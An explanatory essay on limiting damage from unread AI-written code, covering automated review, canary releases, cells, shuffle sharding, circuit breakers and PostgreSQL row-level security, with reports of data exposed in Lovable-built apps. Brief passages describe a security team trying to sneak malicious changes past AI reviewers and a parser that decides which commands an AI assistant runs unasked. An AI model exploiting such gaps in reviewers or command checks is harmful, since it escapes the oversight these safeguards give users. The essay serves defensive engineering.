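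Anthropic combines several of these methods. Clinton says that Claude writes about 80% of the company's merged code, and that the company sorts its code by risk and requires human approval for every change to some codebases. In the other codebases, several AI reviewers with narrow tasks check each pull request, and people later read a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards risky changes. A separate set of tests checks fixed rules, such as that no user can read another's data, and can trigger a manual review. New AI reviewers start by posting comments for people to approve, while the security team tries to get malicious changes past these reviewers.

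Clinton estimates that these automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The rest would still have reached users, so even a company with this much automated review needs to limit the damage a bad change can do.

None of these companies reports how often a boundary stopped a harmful change or reduced its damage. Their results mostly show that teams can identify changes that are unlikely to need undoing, which makes merging unread changes safer.

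### Whether structure and tests can replace reading

StrongDM argues that good specifications and tests make reading the code unnecessary. According to its *Factory*, people still specify what the software should do and correct problems at the level of the whole system. Supporters of automatic approval add that much human review was already superficial. Phamous and colleagues found that, before the new system, people approved over half of pull requests without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes.

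Willison asks how anyone can prove that software works if agents write both the code and the tests. Hiding the scenarios from the coding agent partly answers this, because the agent can't tailor its code to them, but it doesn't help with cases the scenarios leave out. Willison also objects to the cost. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI models, or about $20,000 a month. Rewind says its AI reviews average about $0.73 per pull request, though they do much less than StrongDM's simulations.

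Others would still have people read the code where mistakes could do serious harm. Osmani (2026), in *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, would leave agents unsupervised only where a check uses few resources, runs often and is hard to fake. He wants people to stay involved with login, billing and public interfaces. An O'Reilly article recommends reading every line of a change that directly controls access, money or data integrity, could cause more than 15 minutes of downtime, or would need manual work to undo.

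O'Reilly's test sorts changes mainly by what they are about, so somebody should read the whole discounts module because it affects how much customers pay. But the shop has already put a 20% cap and a £500 daily limit in the payments module, so the team could read the code for those two limits and leave discounts unread, as long as it can afford to lose £500 a day until someone notices a fault. Enforced boundaries let a team also sort changes by how much they could cost.

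People who read only the core still understand everything else poorly. The O'Reilly article suggests ways to limit this, such as having engineers pass a five-question quiz on agent-written code before they submit it. It also suggests treating it as a warning sign when no engineer can explain in ten minutes how data flows through a service. These are practitioners' rules of thumb, and the article offers no controlled evidence that they work.

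Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that StrongDM's approach upsets how people assign legal responsibility for software and that regulators aren't prepared for this. Intercom replies that the engineer who ships a change remains accountable for it, and Rewind holds whoever presses the merge button accountable. These rules settle who has to answer for a failure, but that person may not have known enough about the code to prevent it.

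Stannard's own project, ShellSyntaxTree, is a useful test of these positions because he rarely reads its code, even though a security decision depends on it. It is a parser, a program that breaks text into its meaningful parts, and it analyses the commands that Netclaw, an AI assistant, tries to run on a user's computer. If a command matches a pattern the user has already approved, Netclaw runs it without asking. Netclaw could therefore run something the user never allowed if the parser misreads a command.

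Stannard gives three conditions that he thinks make it reasonable to leave this code unread:

- The job is narrow. The parser describes how a command is built, makes no judgement about whether it is safe, and reports any command too complex to analyse.
- Checking is cheap. The project can run thousands of example commands, with their expected results, in under a minute.
- Feedback is quick. Stannard also runs Netclaw, so he can turn a failure there into a new test within a day or two.

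He says most projects don't meet these conditions and that people should still read most code written by language models. Consumer applications handle personal data, passwords and outside services, which take a lot of work to check.

Even for the parser, thousands of successful examples don't prove that it is correct, and an attacker would look for a command they don't cover. This matters because Netclaw relies on the parser to enforce a boundary, which makes it part of the trusted core. The discounts module fits Stannard's conditions better. Its job is just as narrow, the shop could test it on thousands of past orders, and the limits in payments hold even if those tests miss something.

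### When the boundaries stop fitting the product

Dexter Horthy, the founder of HumanLayer, stopped reading his product's code and later had to throw the product away. In Heavybit's podcast interview *The Limits of Lights-Out Coding with Dexter Horthy*, he says that by late 2025 starting again had become easier than fixing everything that was wrong. Osmani reports that nobody had looked at the code for about four months.

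Horthy blames the way companies train coding models. Models can practise on problems that a test can check quickly, but the problems caused by a poor design appear only after months. He expects that even the latest models, given five new features a day for six weeks, would produce code in which each repair breaks something else. He concedes that with every new model, a team can build more software without caring about the code. HumanLayer sells tools for planning code before agents write it, so Horthy has a commercial interest in this view, but his own product's failure is evidence against his earlier practice. Pan and colleagues' experiment on agents building on their own code can't settle the matter, because its sequences were only three changes long.

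OpenAI's team saw similar decay and kept going. Lopopolo says Codex copied whatever patterns it found, including bad ones, and engineers at first spent every Friday cleaning up. They then wrote down rules for good code and had background agents look for violations and submit small repairs, most of which a person can review in less than a minute. Horthy replies that a general request to improve the code rarely produces anything he keeps, because the model has no standard for well-organised code. Naming a particular fault works better, and Osmani describes a nightly job of Horthy's that repairs only one kind of fault.

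The two therefore agree that people have to decide what counts as a fault, and that agents can do much of the repair. Lopopolo says that OpenAI doesn't yet know whether this will be enough over several years.

Enforced boundaries could limit the damage from this kind of decay. If the shop's discounts code becomes impossible to change, an agent can write a new version from the interface and the contract tests, leaving the other four modules as they are. Horthy's team, by contrast, had to rebuild its whole product. But the new version will keep only the behaviour that somebody recorded, so it may lose unrecorded behaviour that customers depend on.

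The interface can also weaken as it passes more data. The discounts module begins by receiving a list of items and a coupon code. A first-order offer adds a yes-or-no field, a birthday offer adds a date of birth, and free delivery to some areas adds a postcode. Eventually an agent passes the whole customer record, because that is simpler than adding another field. Every import check and contract test still passes, but a module that once received no customer data now receives customers' personal details.

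Requiring an owner's approval for each interface change slows this down, provided the owner considers where the new feature belongs. The accounts module already has customers' birthdays, so it could work out who qualifies for the birthday offer and give the cart a yes or no to pass on to the discounts module. The discounts module would never receive a date of birth. InfoQ accepts that such approvals cause friction, since an agent can't add even a new type of message by itself. It argues that a person should have to step in when the basic design needs to change, because agents tend to take shortcuts that solve the immediate task but weaken the system over time.

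## Limiting how many users a faulty release reaches

Some faults in unread changes will get past every check before release. Even without knowing what the code does, a team can release and run it in ways that limit how many users these faults affect.

### Starting with a small share of traffic

In a canary release, a team gives a new version a small share of traffic, watches the results, and sends it more traffic only if nothing looks wrong. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a new version that fails on 20% of requests. The overall error rate is 20% until engineers repair the version if it receives all the traffic at once, but only 1% if it receives 5% of the traffic.

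Slack, the workplace messaging company, has described a longer sequence. A new version goes first to servers that take no public traffic, then to servers for some of Slack's own workspaces, and then to about 2% of live traffic. If the charts stay stable, Slack raises the share to 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and finally 100%. When a fault reaches live traffic, engineers restore the previous version at once and investigate afterwards.

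Facebook used similar stages in 2011, when Kent Beck, a programmer well known for advocating unit tests, joined the company. Engineered Intelligence's *Windows on Black Boxes* recounts that Beck wrote unit tests for his first feature there and still caused an incident, through connected code he hadn't found. Facebook's staff used new features before the public did, and a phased release then limited any damage to a few million people.

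A team can also use a feature flag to choose who gets new code. A feature flag is a switch that turns released code on or off without a new release. The shop could install the old and new discounts modules side by side and use the flag to select one for each customer. If the selection is based on customer number, nobody's price changes between the cart and the checkout. Blameless' *Canary Deployments* describes using flags to open new features to a growing share of users. Turning the flag off takes seconds because the old code is still installed.

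A flag controls only the code behind it. If the agent also edited a helper that other modules share, that edit affects every customer even with the flag off. The new module could also use up memory as soon as the program starts, before any customer reaches the flag. An import rule or a named owner for the shared helper can prevent the first problem, and running the module in its own compartment prevents the second.

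### Telling a bad release from a good one

An overall error rate of 1% may not stand out from everyday errors, so Google recommends separating the figures for each version. CloudKitchens, which processes food orders, starts two small groups of servers for each release, one with the new code and one with the old, then uses a statistical test to check whether they differ by more than chance would explain. Dauginis and Chen explain in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that comparing two freshly started groups makes it easier to detect problems at startup, such as unusual memory use. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* also advises against comparing a canary with the servers already in production.

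Slack's release tool looks for sudden changes using fixed thresholds and a Z-score, according to DX's *How Slack automates deploys*. The Z-score is the latest value minus the average, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much the values usually vary). If checkout errors average 10 a minute with a standard deviation of 3, then 22 errors in a minute gives a Z-score of 4, which would rarely happen by chance.

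Google advises choosing at most about a dozen measures, starting with what users notice, such as failed requests and slow responses. Spinnaker warns that a large group of measures can pass even if one of them fails. The shop should give the average discount its own check, because a module that takes 20% off every order produces no errors.

The shop also has too few orders for a small canary to reveal much. At 500 orders an hour, a 2% canary handles ten orders an hour, so an automatic check after 15 minutes can examine only two or three. That may be enough if every order has the wrong discount. If the new module breaks one checkout in ten, there is only about a one in four chance that any of those orders fails. A 20% canary lasting two hours would handle 200 orders and produce about 20 failures, enough to spot easily, but it would expose 80 times as many orders to the new module.

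Even at large companies, a small canary can't detect every problem. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* says a canary can reveal a fivefold rise in crashes, but the sample is too small to detect subtle effects.

### What operators have measured

Slack's *Deploy Safety* reports that the company's own changes had triggered 73% of incidents affecting customers. In mid-2023 Slack set a goal of detecting and undoing bad releases within 10 minutes automatically, or within 20 minutes when people had to step in. It also aimed to detect them before they reached 10% of its servers. By January 2025, the hours of customer impact from the more serious incidents caused by changes were 90% below their peak in the quarter from February to April 2024. The hours fell sharply after Slack introduced automatic rollback, in which software restores the previous version without waiting for a person.

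Measuring from the worst quarter exaggerates the improvement, since a better quarter would probably have followed an unusually bad one anyway. Customer impact also fell in the programme's first quarter, before Slack changed any software. Slack ran many projects at once and chose which medium-severity incidents to count. The timing suggests that automatic rollback helped, but the data can't show how much of the 90% reduction it accounts for.

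At CloudKitchens, bad releases once triggered well over 75% of outages, and finding and undoing one could take more than an hour. Dauginis and Chen report that canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025, 82% more than in the previous quarter, while the number of canary releases rose by 28%. They credit the increase in blocked releases to improvements to the system, though a fall in code quality would also have led to more blocked releases. Many of these releases could have affected users, but the company doesn't say how many would have.

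The first version of CloudKitchens' system undid a release whenever any check failed, and unreliable checks caused so many false alarms that engineers became frustrated. Now only the most reliable checks undo a release immediately. A less reliable check alerts an engineer, and an experimental one only records its result. The company estimates how often the system is wrong by labelling a sample of releases by hand and the rest with a language model, but it hasn't published the error rates.

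Davidovič and Beyer (2018), in *Canary Analysis Service*, describe a shared system at Google that evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day. They say it had probably prevented hundreds of outages serious enough to require a written investigation, and that teams not using it had noticeably more such outages. Part of that difference may be because teams that used it were also more careful in other ways.

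Google's engineers considered an experiment in which they would release some changes despite the system's warnings and measure the damage. They expected no clear result because many things affect how bad an outage becomes. Instead of running the experiment, they studied large outages that the system had missed, to find out which extra features would have prevented them.

Waze, which makes a navigation app, estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users notice. The estimate appears in *Canary analysis*, a Google Cloud post about Google's canary software.

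### Faults that lie dormant

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, and its team releases each version to 10,000 of them, then to 100,000 in total, and then to everyone. Suppose also that the team has a 90% chance of catching a fault at each of the first two stages.

| When the team catches the fault | Chance | Users exposed | Chance × users |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 10,000 users | 90% | 10,000 | 9,000 |
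| At 100,000 users | 9% | 100,000 | 9,000 |
| After full release | 1% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected exposure | | | 28,000 |

Staging therefore reduces expected exposure from 1,000,000 users to 28,000. But the calculation assumes that a fault which escapes the first stage still has a 90% chance of being caught at the second. Some faults produce no symptoms at either stage. If 20% of faults lie dormant until everyone has the new version, expected exposure becomes

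0.8 × 28,000 + 0.2 × 1,000,000 = 222,400.

Dormant faults now account for 200,000 of the 222,400, or 90%. Improving the early stages hardly helps, as the next table shows.

| Improvement | Expected exposure |
|---|---|
| None | 222,400 |
| Cut the first stage from 10,000 users to 1,000 | 215,920 |
| Catch every fault that isn't dormant at the first stage | 208,000 |
| Halve the share of dormant faults to 10% | 125,200 |

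A team with these figures should focus on exposing dormant faults earlier. Google notes that performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a team that releases at a quiet hour can miss them. If the shop released its new discounts module on a Tuesday morning, it might not discover until Saturday that the module is too slow for a busy checkout. A canary that ran through the weekend would reveal this. A fault in a Christmas offer would still get through unless the team tested the module with December dates.

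Other faults escape because the comparison is misleading. Dauginis and Chen give the example of a release that deletes an important endpoint, a call that other programs rely on. The canary then has no figures for that call to compare with the old version's, and the system can't determine whether somebody deleted it on purpose. CloudKitchens has also had outages after a release changed a data format in a way the old version couldn't read. Only the canary servers could read the new format, so they had fewer errors than the old ones and looked healthier. The company now also tracks important operations from start to finish across all the services they use. In the shop, this would mean checking that customers who start a checkout still complete their orders at the usual rate.

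Rollback still limits the damage once everyone has the new version, but only if the team is monitoring discounts when the fault appears, which may be weeks after the canary ended.

### Dividing customers into cells

A 2% canary that shares a database with the rest of the shop can still damage all the data in that database. Cells reduce this risk by dividing the data as well as the traffic. *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2023), from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes each cell as a complete copy of a service, with its own servers and database, that serves a fixed share of the customers. A simple router sends each request to the right cell, using a value such as the customer's number. AWS says its teams have used cells for more than a decade.

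With ten equal cells, a failure in one leaves 90% of requests unaffected. The team releases a new version to one or a few cells at a time, and restores the old version there if anything goes wrong. If the new discounts module gains access to the accounts table, it can copy only the addresses of customers in the cells already running that module.

Some data can't be divided between customers. The shop can put each customer's cart and account in one cell, but all its customers buy from the same warehouse. If every cell keeps its own count of the stock, two cells could sell the same last lamp. The shop could give each cell a fixed allotment, but then one cell might run out while another still has lamps. Or all the cells could call one shared stock service, but a failure there could affect every customer. AWS warns that dependencies between cells can quickly cancel out the benefit of using them.

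Ten cells might together fail ten times as often as one large system, with each failure affecting a tenth as many users. Average availability would then be the same, but an outage of the whole shop would be less likely. AWS argues that average availability also improves, because a team can test a small cell to its limits and repair it faster, but it gives no measurements.

Cells concentrate the harm on fewer people. AWS asks readers whether they would prefer that 5% of every customer's requests fail or that every request from 5% of customers fails. In the first case, a shop customer whose payment fails can usually try again, but in the second, the affected 5% can't buy anything until the team repairs their cell.

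Slack uses the word "cell" differently, to mean the servers at one site. In June 2021 a network link to one of its cloud provider's sites failed intermittently, and users had trouble even though Slack ran at several sites. Over about 18 months, the company rearranged its most critical services so that each server communicates only with others at the same site. It aimed to be able to move most traffic away from a faulty site within five minutes, and it can adjust a site's share of traffic in steps of 1%.

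Slack can move customers from any of these sites to another, whereas an AWS cell normally serves only its own customers. Slack's design therefore helps when a site fails, but not when a faulty release has already reached every site, because customers would get the same faulty code at the new site.

### Shuffle sharding

Some faults appear only when a customer sends an unusual request. Suppose the shop has eight workers, which are servers that each run the whole program, and the discounts module crashes on any cart with more than 1,000 items. If every worker can serve every customer, one customer who keeps submitting such a cart will crash one worker after another until the whole shop is down.

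If the eight workers are split into four fixed pairs, the cart can crash only one pair, but the quarter of customers assigned to that pair lose service. Shuffle sharding instead assigns each customer any two of the eight workers, so customers share workers in many different combinations. Amazon Builders' Library's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* uses the same example of eight workers, which form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 possible pairs. If the troublesome customer has workers 1 and 4, the other customers fall into three groups.

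| Another customer's workers | Pairs out of 28 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Both 1 and 4 | 1 | No service |
| One of 1 and 4 | 12 | One worker left |
| Neither | 15 | No effect |

Only about 1 customer in 28 loses service completely. The 12 pairs in the middle row cover 43% of customers, who avoid an outage only if a request that fails on one worker can be retried on the other, and if the surviving workers have enough spare capacity for the extra load.

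The number of possible server combinations rises quickly as a service adds servers. Amazon's Route 53, which directs internet traffic to the right servers, has 2,048 virtual servers and assigns four to each customer's domain, giving about 730 billion combinations. Amazon says no two domains share more than two of the four. If attackers flood one domain with traffic, every other domain still has at least two servers that the attack doesn't reach. Cortex's *Shuffle Sharding* describes the same method in a data system shared by many customers, where one customer could otherwise use up the memory they all need.

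Shuffle sharding protects against requests that cause harm, and AWS describes it as a way to isolate problems specific to a user or customer. It doesn't help when a release fails on every request, because all eight workers run the same faulty code. But it can limit the damage when an unread change contains a fault that only one customer's requests trigger, as with the 1,000-item cart.

### Separate pools and circuit breakers

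A faulty component can also stop the others by using up a resource they share. Suppose the shop can handle 50 requests at a time, and the new discounts module stops answering. Without the rule that charges full price after a second without an answer, every checkout would get stuck. At 500 orders an hour, the shop would reach its limit in six minutes, and customers couldn't even open the home page, which doesn't use the discounts module. With the rule, each checkout waits only a second for the module, but a sale that brought in 50 checkouts a second would still keep the shop at its limit.

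A bulkhead prevents this by giving each part of the system its own fixed number of places. If at most ten requests can wait for discounts at once, the other 40 places stay free for the rest of the shop. An eleventh checkout charges full price instead of waiting. The limit works whether the module has a bug, is overloaded or has stopped.

The same idea applies to background jobs, such as sending receipts or resizing pictures. *Workload Isolation with Queue Sharding* (Perham, 2019) gives the example of a user who adds 100,000 jobs at once. Perham recommends separate queues for critical, ordinary and bulk work, so that a backlog of bulk jobs can't block the critical ones. Other users' bulk jobs still have to wait, perhaps for an hour or two, so Perham suggests shuffle sharding the queues to reduce that delay.

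The one-second rule keeps the checkout working but makes every customer wait that second. A circuit breaker avoids most of the waiting. After, for example, five failures in a row, it stops calls to the discounts module, and the checkout charges full price immediately. Every 30 seconds it lets one request through as a test, and it resumes normal calls once a test succeeds. Slack reports that circuit breakers in the system that builds and tests its code prevented failures from spreading internally, though this is a different setting from a live shop.

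A circuit breaker responds only to failures it can detect. If the module quickly returns a valid but wrong discount, the breaker lets it through every time.

### What escapes these limits

Google says that most of its incidents start when it releases a new program or new configuration (the settings that tell a program how to behave). Teams that stage their code often forget to stage their settings and data. For example, if somebody enters 100% instead of 10% in the shop's coupon table, and the table is copied everywhere at once, every server reads the new value within seconds. Neither the canary nor the cells help in that case, though the 20% cap in payments still applies. Turning a feature flag from 0% to 100% in one step has the same effect as an unstaged release.

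Cells also depend on a few shared parts. AWS calls the router a single point of failure, and *REL10-BP04 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of impact* (2022) warns that a complicated system for matching customers to cells only moves the problem to the router. The control plane, which creates cells and sends routers the map of customers to cells, is more likely to fail than the parts that serve requests. AWS therefore has routers keep the latest map in memory so that they keep working if the control plane stops. This doesn't help if the control plane sends every router a wrong map, so the router and control plane belong in the trusted core, along with the release settings.

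A canary can also damage the old version it is compared with. If the new discounts module overloads a database that both versions use, both slow down. The Google system that Davidovič and Beyer describe checks only whether the canary performs worse than the old version, so it could pass a canary that harms both equally. Google recommends adding absolute limits, such as a maximum time for any checkout.

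People can also defeat the process. Davidovič and Beyer report that some engineers at Google ignored a failed canary and released broken software. Google's system also learned from past results, so repeated attempts to release the same fault could make it treat the fault as normal. At PagerDuty, according to Datadog, a canary triggered an alert, but the team always removed the canary before the full release. Removing it cleared the alert before the developer looked at it, and nobody stopped the release.

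Database changes can make rollback unsafe. Suppose a new release of discounts changes how the coupon table stores percentages, from 10 to 0.10. If the team restores the old code but not the old data, a 10% coupon takes off only 0.1%. A safer method is to add a second column for the new format and fill in both columns. The team then switches the code to the new column and deletes the old one only when it no longer expects to roll back. An agent might do all of this in a single pull request, so the merge gate should require a separate release for each step.

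Rolling back a release cannot recall emails or reverse payments it has already sent. Google warns that even artificial test traffic on a billing system might charge real cards. Copying real customers' requests to a new version and discarding its responses carries the same risk if the new version also contacts the card company.

The shop can delay some of these effects until it is more confident in the release. It can reserve the money on a customer's card at checkout and collect it only when the goods leave the warehouse, which gives the team time to cancel a wrong charge. It can hold marketing emails for an hour, so that a rollback can also delete any that haven't been sent. It can't delay password resets, because customers need them immediately.

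Releasing a new version to a small share of customers also doesn't limit how many emails it can send. A faulty module that receives only 2% of traffic can still email every customer while handling a single request. Preventing this requires a separate limit on the number of emails, enforced by a component the module can't change.

### What the limits cost

Isolation needs spare capacity. If the shop's eight workers share all the traffic, each can be up to 87.5% busy and the other seven can handle everything if one fails. In fixed pairs, each worker can be at most 50% busy, because its partner has to take all of its load if it fails. Shuffle sharding spreads a failed worker's customers over several others, and Amazon says it usually adds no cost. In a blue/green release, a team keeps two full copies of a service and switches traffic from one to the other. Switching back is easy, but Google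 notes that running both copies takes twice the resources.

Cells need extra tools to release, monitor and repair each copy. With 100 cells instead of ten, a failure in one cell affects 1% of customers instead of 10%, but the team has 100 copies to run. Load can also become uneven across cells. If the router assigns customers by ranges of numbers, one range may produce far more traffic than another, and a single large customer can outgrow a cell. AWS advises teams to build a way to move customers between cells from the start. For a shop with 500 orders an hour, a canary, a cap on discounts and fast rollback would probably be worth the effort long before cells were.

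A few feature flags are easy to manage, but they accumulate. Ten independent on-off flags allow 1,024 combinations, and no team is likely to test them all. The code behind an old flag can stop working without anyone noticing until somebody turns the flag on. An agent may also copy that code because it looks current. The team can give each flag an expiry date and have the merge gate reject new work on code whose flag has expired.

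Canaries take time, and there is less time for each change when agents produce more of them. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries make it hard to tell which change caused a problem. If the team can't fit in more releases, each release has to contain more changes. *The Scary Thing About Automating Deploys* reports about 150 changes on a normal day for Slack's main application. Slack has elsewhere described about 12 scheduled releases a day, which would mean about 12 changes in each. If one change in 100 is faulty, a release of 12 changes has an 11% chance of containing a fault, and a release of 24 has a 21% chance. Rolling back a release also removes its good changes, and somebody has to find the faulty one. A team that keeps the discounts module behind its own flag can turn off that one change and leave the others running.

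## Permissions and limits in the database, and what scans of live apps found

The database can limit the damage a faulty release does to the shop's records. PostgreSQL, a widely used free database, can enforce rules that reject a command no matter which code sent it. An agent can rewrite the application every day without weakening those rules, provided the application connects with credentials that don't permit changing them.

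### A database role for each module

Until now the discounts module has had no database password. Suppose the shop starts an offer that takes the price of the cheapest bulb off any lamp. The module now needs the whole price list, because the bulb may not be in the cart. The team can create a role, which is a database account with its own password and permissions, and let it read that one table:

```
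CREATE ROLE discounts LOGIN PASSWORD '...';
GRANT SELECT ON prices TO discounts;
```

A new role can't read or change existing tables until somebody grants it access. If the unread code tries to add an order, PostgreSQL returns the error "permission denied for table orders" and changes nothing. The team can therefore read the grants to see which tables the module can reach.

A grant can also cover individual columns. The *Row Security Policies* chapter of PostgreSQL's manual gives the example of a user table in which everyone can read names and phone numbers but only the administrator can read the stored passwords. The shop could let its discounts code read each item's selling price but not what the shop paid its supplier.

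Separate roles don't help if the modules can read each other's passwords. In a single process, the discounts code can use a connection that the accounts module has already opened, so each module also needs a run-time boundary.

Many applications use one database role for everything, and often that role owns the tables, so it can change their rules or delete them. Even a team that doesn't divide its modules should have one role that owns the tables and runs migrations (the scripts that change a database's structure) and another, without those rights, for the live program. Migrations can undo every safeguard described here, and agents write them too, so these files need a named owner who approves each change.

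### How a row-level policy works

The web module has to read the orders table so that customers can look up their own orders. With an ordinary grant it can read everyone's, and one forgotten condition in its code would show a customer somebody else's purchases. Row-level security adds a rule that PostgreSQL applies to each row:

```
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders TO web
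    USING (customer = current_setting('shop.customer'));
```

The last line compares the customer named in the row with a value that the program sets at the start of each request, here the logged-in customer. Suppose Alice logs in and the web code sends `SELECT * FROM orders`, which selects every order in the shop. PostgreSQL tests the rule on each row, normally before it checks the query's own conditions, and skips the rows that fail. Alice gets only her own orders, even though the programmer didn't filter the query by customer. The same policy prevents the web code from editing Bob's orders or creating one in his name.

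The code may not detect that PostgreSQL has blocked a change. When a user in the manual's example tries to rename the administrator, the database returns "UPDATE 0", which means the command ran but changed no rows. Unread code that ignores the count would wrongly report the edit to the customer as saved.

Several ordinary situations change what a policy does or switch it off altogether.

| Situation | Rows the web code can reach |
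|---|---|
| Nobody has enabled row-level security on the table | All of them, within the role's grants |
| Somebody has enabled it but written no policy | None |
| The web code connects as the table's owner | All, unless the team has forced the owner to obey policies |
| It connects as an administrator, or with a role exempt from policies | All |
| A later policy allows every row | All, because a row needs to satisfy only one ordinary policy |
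| It empties the table with the `TRUNCATE` command | All, if the role has permission to use that command |

If an application connects as the table's owner, the policy has no effect, which is easy to miss because the policy is visibly in place. A later policy matters most for unread changes, because an agent can add one that opens the whole table without touching the original rule. PostgreSQL also has restrictive policies, which every row must satisfy whatever the other policies allow. The shop could use one for any rule that later changes must not loosen.

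The shop's policy also depends on the web code to identify the customer correctly. If a fault sets the customer to Bob during Alice's visit, Alice sees Bob's orders. The policy protects against a forgotten condition but not against this fault, so the few lines that identify the customer belong to the trusted core.

Experts get policies wrong too. PostgreSQL's *Doc*, the note on a correction to the manual, reports that an example policy in the manual restricted what a row could look like after a change but not which rows a user could change. Under that policy, users could have deleted other people's rows or taken ownership of them, contrary to what the manual claimed.

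### Limits on values and totals

Permissions decide who can write a row. A constraint decides which values the row can contain:

```
ALTER TABLE orders ADD CONSTRAINT discount_cap
    CHECK (discount >= 0 AND discount <= 0.20 * full_price);
```

The shop's 20% cap on discounts has so far been a few lines in the payments module, where an agent working on payments could remove it by accident. If the cap is a database constraint instead, it stays in place however the application is rewritten. On a £40 order, PostgreSQL then accepts a discount of £8 and rejects one of £9, whichever module sends it. The constraint only partly prevents the harm a module can do within its permissions, since a module can still give everybody 20% off.

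The constraint only compares two numbers in the same row. Code that writes both could inflate the full price, or record a £40 lamp as a £4 lamp with no discount. The team can prevent this with a trigger, a procedure that the database runs whenever somebody adds or changes a row. The trigger fills in the full price from the price list and ignores what the application sent. The team also needs to make both columns compulsory, because PostgreSQL accepts a row if a missing value leaves the result of the check unknown.

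The database can't check how much the payments module charges the card, so someone still has to read that code and confirm that it charges the amount in the saved order. The module should also save the order before charging the card. Otherwise, the database could reject the order after the customer has paid.

The £500 daily limit also needs a trigger, because this kind of constraint checks only one row at a time. The trigger can add each discount to a running total for the day, in a small table with its own constraint that the total may not pass £500. Suppose the shop has given away £490 when two orders arrive together, each with £8 off. Both orders update the same row, so PostgreSQL makes one wait for the other. The first brings the total to £498, and the database rejects the second, which the checkout can then resubmit at full price. If the trigger instead read the total and then decided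 whether to allow the discount, it might read £490 for both orders and let the total reach £506. The application's role has no permission to edit the totals, so the trigger runs with its owner's rights.

A similar counter can cap refunds per hour or password resets per customer. *If You Vibe Code an App for Work* (Yar, 2026) recommends limiting the rate of logins, emails, uploads and every call to a paid service. Yar, who has programmed for 30 years, also advises setting billing limits with the provider, because the app's own code may be at fault. If the shop's email company limits the shop to 2,000 messages a day, a module that loops through the customer list can send no more than that, provided the module's key can't raise the limit.

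### Keeping old data recoverable

A faulty accounts module could replace every customer's address with the word "unknown". The module has permission to edit addresses, and "unknown" is valid text, so no grant or constraint would block the change. The database can still keep the old addresses.

An append-only ledger is a table where a role can add rows but can't change or delete them. The shop could keep store credit this way. A £10 gift card adds an entry of +£10, a £4 purchase adds −£4, and the customer's balance is the sum, £6. If a faulty module credits the customer with £1,000, the team can find the entry and cancel it with another, though the ledger can't stop the customer from spending the money first. If the shop stored only the balance and the module overwrote it, the £6 figure would be lost.

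Under delayed deletion, the application marks a row as deleted, and a separate job with its own role removes it after, say, 30 days. The application has no permission to delete anything. If an unread change marks every customer as deleted, nobody can log in, but the team can restore all the accounts by clearing the marks. For edits such as the lost addresses, a trigger can copy the old version of each row into a history table. These methods keep personal data for longer, so the shop needs a faster way to erase it when customers ask.

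Backups allow recovery from faults that the other safeguards miss, including a bad migration. They should be in a separate account that the live program's credentials can't open, preferably in storage that blocks deletion for a fixed period. A shop that takes 500 orders an hour and makes one backup a night could lose up to 12,000 orders. It should therefore also save the database's log of changes continuously, so that it can restore the data to its state just before the fault. In PostgreSQL, a row-level policy could silently leave rows out of a backup, but there is a setting that produces an error instead.

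### Research systems that distrusted web code

Long before agents wrote code, researchers built web servers on the assumption that the application might be faulty or hostile. Maxwell Krohn's OKWS, from 2004, ran each part of a website as a separate process with no direct access to the database. Each process sent its requests to a go-between, which accepted only the queries on that process's list. An attacker who took over the search page could therefore run only the search page's queries. The dating site OkCupid, which Krohn helped found, used the system.

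Row-level rules no longer control data once a query has returned it. Hails, which Daniel Giffin, Amit Levy and colleagues presented in 2012, addresses this by labelling data with who may receive it. Its runtime tracks the labels through the program and blocks the data from being sent to anyone else. In the shop, a module could read Alice's address to work out the postage, but could not show it to Bob or send it to an outside website. This comes close to enforcing noninterference on a working web application, while keeping the policies separate from the untrusted code.

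Few commercial backends adopted either design, probably because of the extra work for programmers. OKWS required them to divide a site into processes and list every query in advance, and Hails required them to write in Haskell. Popular web frameworks instead let all the code share a pool of connections under one database role. As long as colleagues wrote and reviewed that code, there was less reason to treat it as hostile.

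### What scans of AI-built apps found

Row-level security became common through Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases. Supabase gives each database a web address that code in a visitor's browser can call directly, so a small app doesn't need its own backend. The app's page contains a public key that anyone can copy. Row-level policies determine what a person with that key can read and change. If they are missing, the whole table may be open to any visitor.

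Lovable, a tool that builds web apps from written instructions, connects many of its apps to Supabase. In March 2025, Matt Palmer altered one request from a Lovable-built site called Linkable and received its whole table of users, with about 500 email addresses. Palmer and his colleague Kody Low then wrote a script that visited the homepages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase. The script recorded each page's requests to outside services and altered them to try to retrieve everything. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) reports that 303 endpoints, in 170 of the projects (10.3%), had inadequate policies. These endpoints exposed names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to paid services, among other data. Both researchers worked at Replit, which competes with Lovable, but they published an outline of their method and samples of their findings.

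In May, Palmer tested Linkable again. Its policies now seemed to restrict logged-in users, but a request without login details could still read everything. Such a request could also write, and Palmer used one to add a record that marked him as having paid. Correct row policies would have blocked this, and so would a column grant that let only the payment system set the payment status.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's copy of an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, rates the problem's severity at 9.3 out of 10. It also records Lovable's objection that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data. Lovable had added a security scan in April 2025, but Palmer found that it checked only whether a policy existed, so a faulty policy could still pass. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*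 describes an educational app, found in February 2026, whose access check blocked logged-in users and gave anonymous visitors full access, exposing 18,697 user records.

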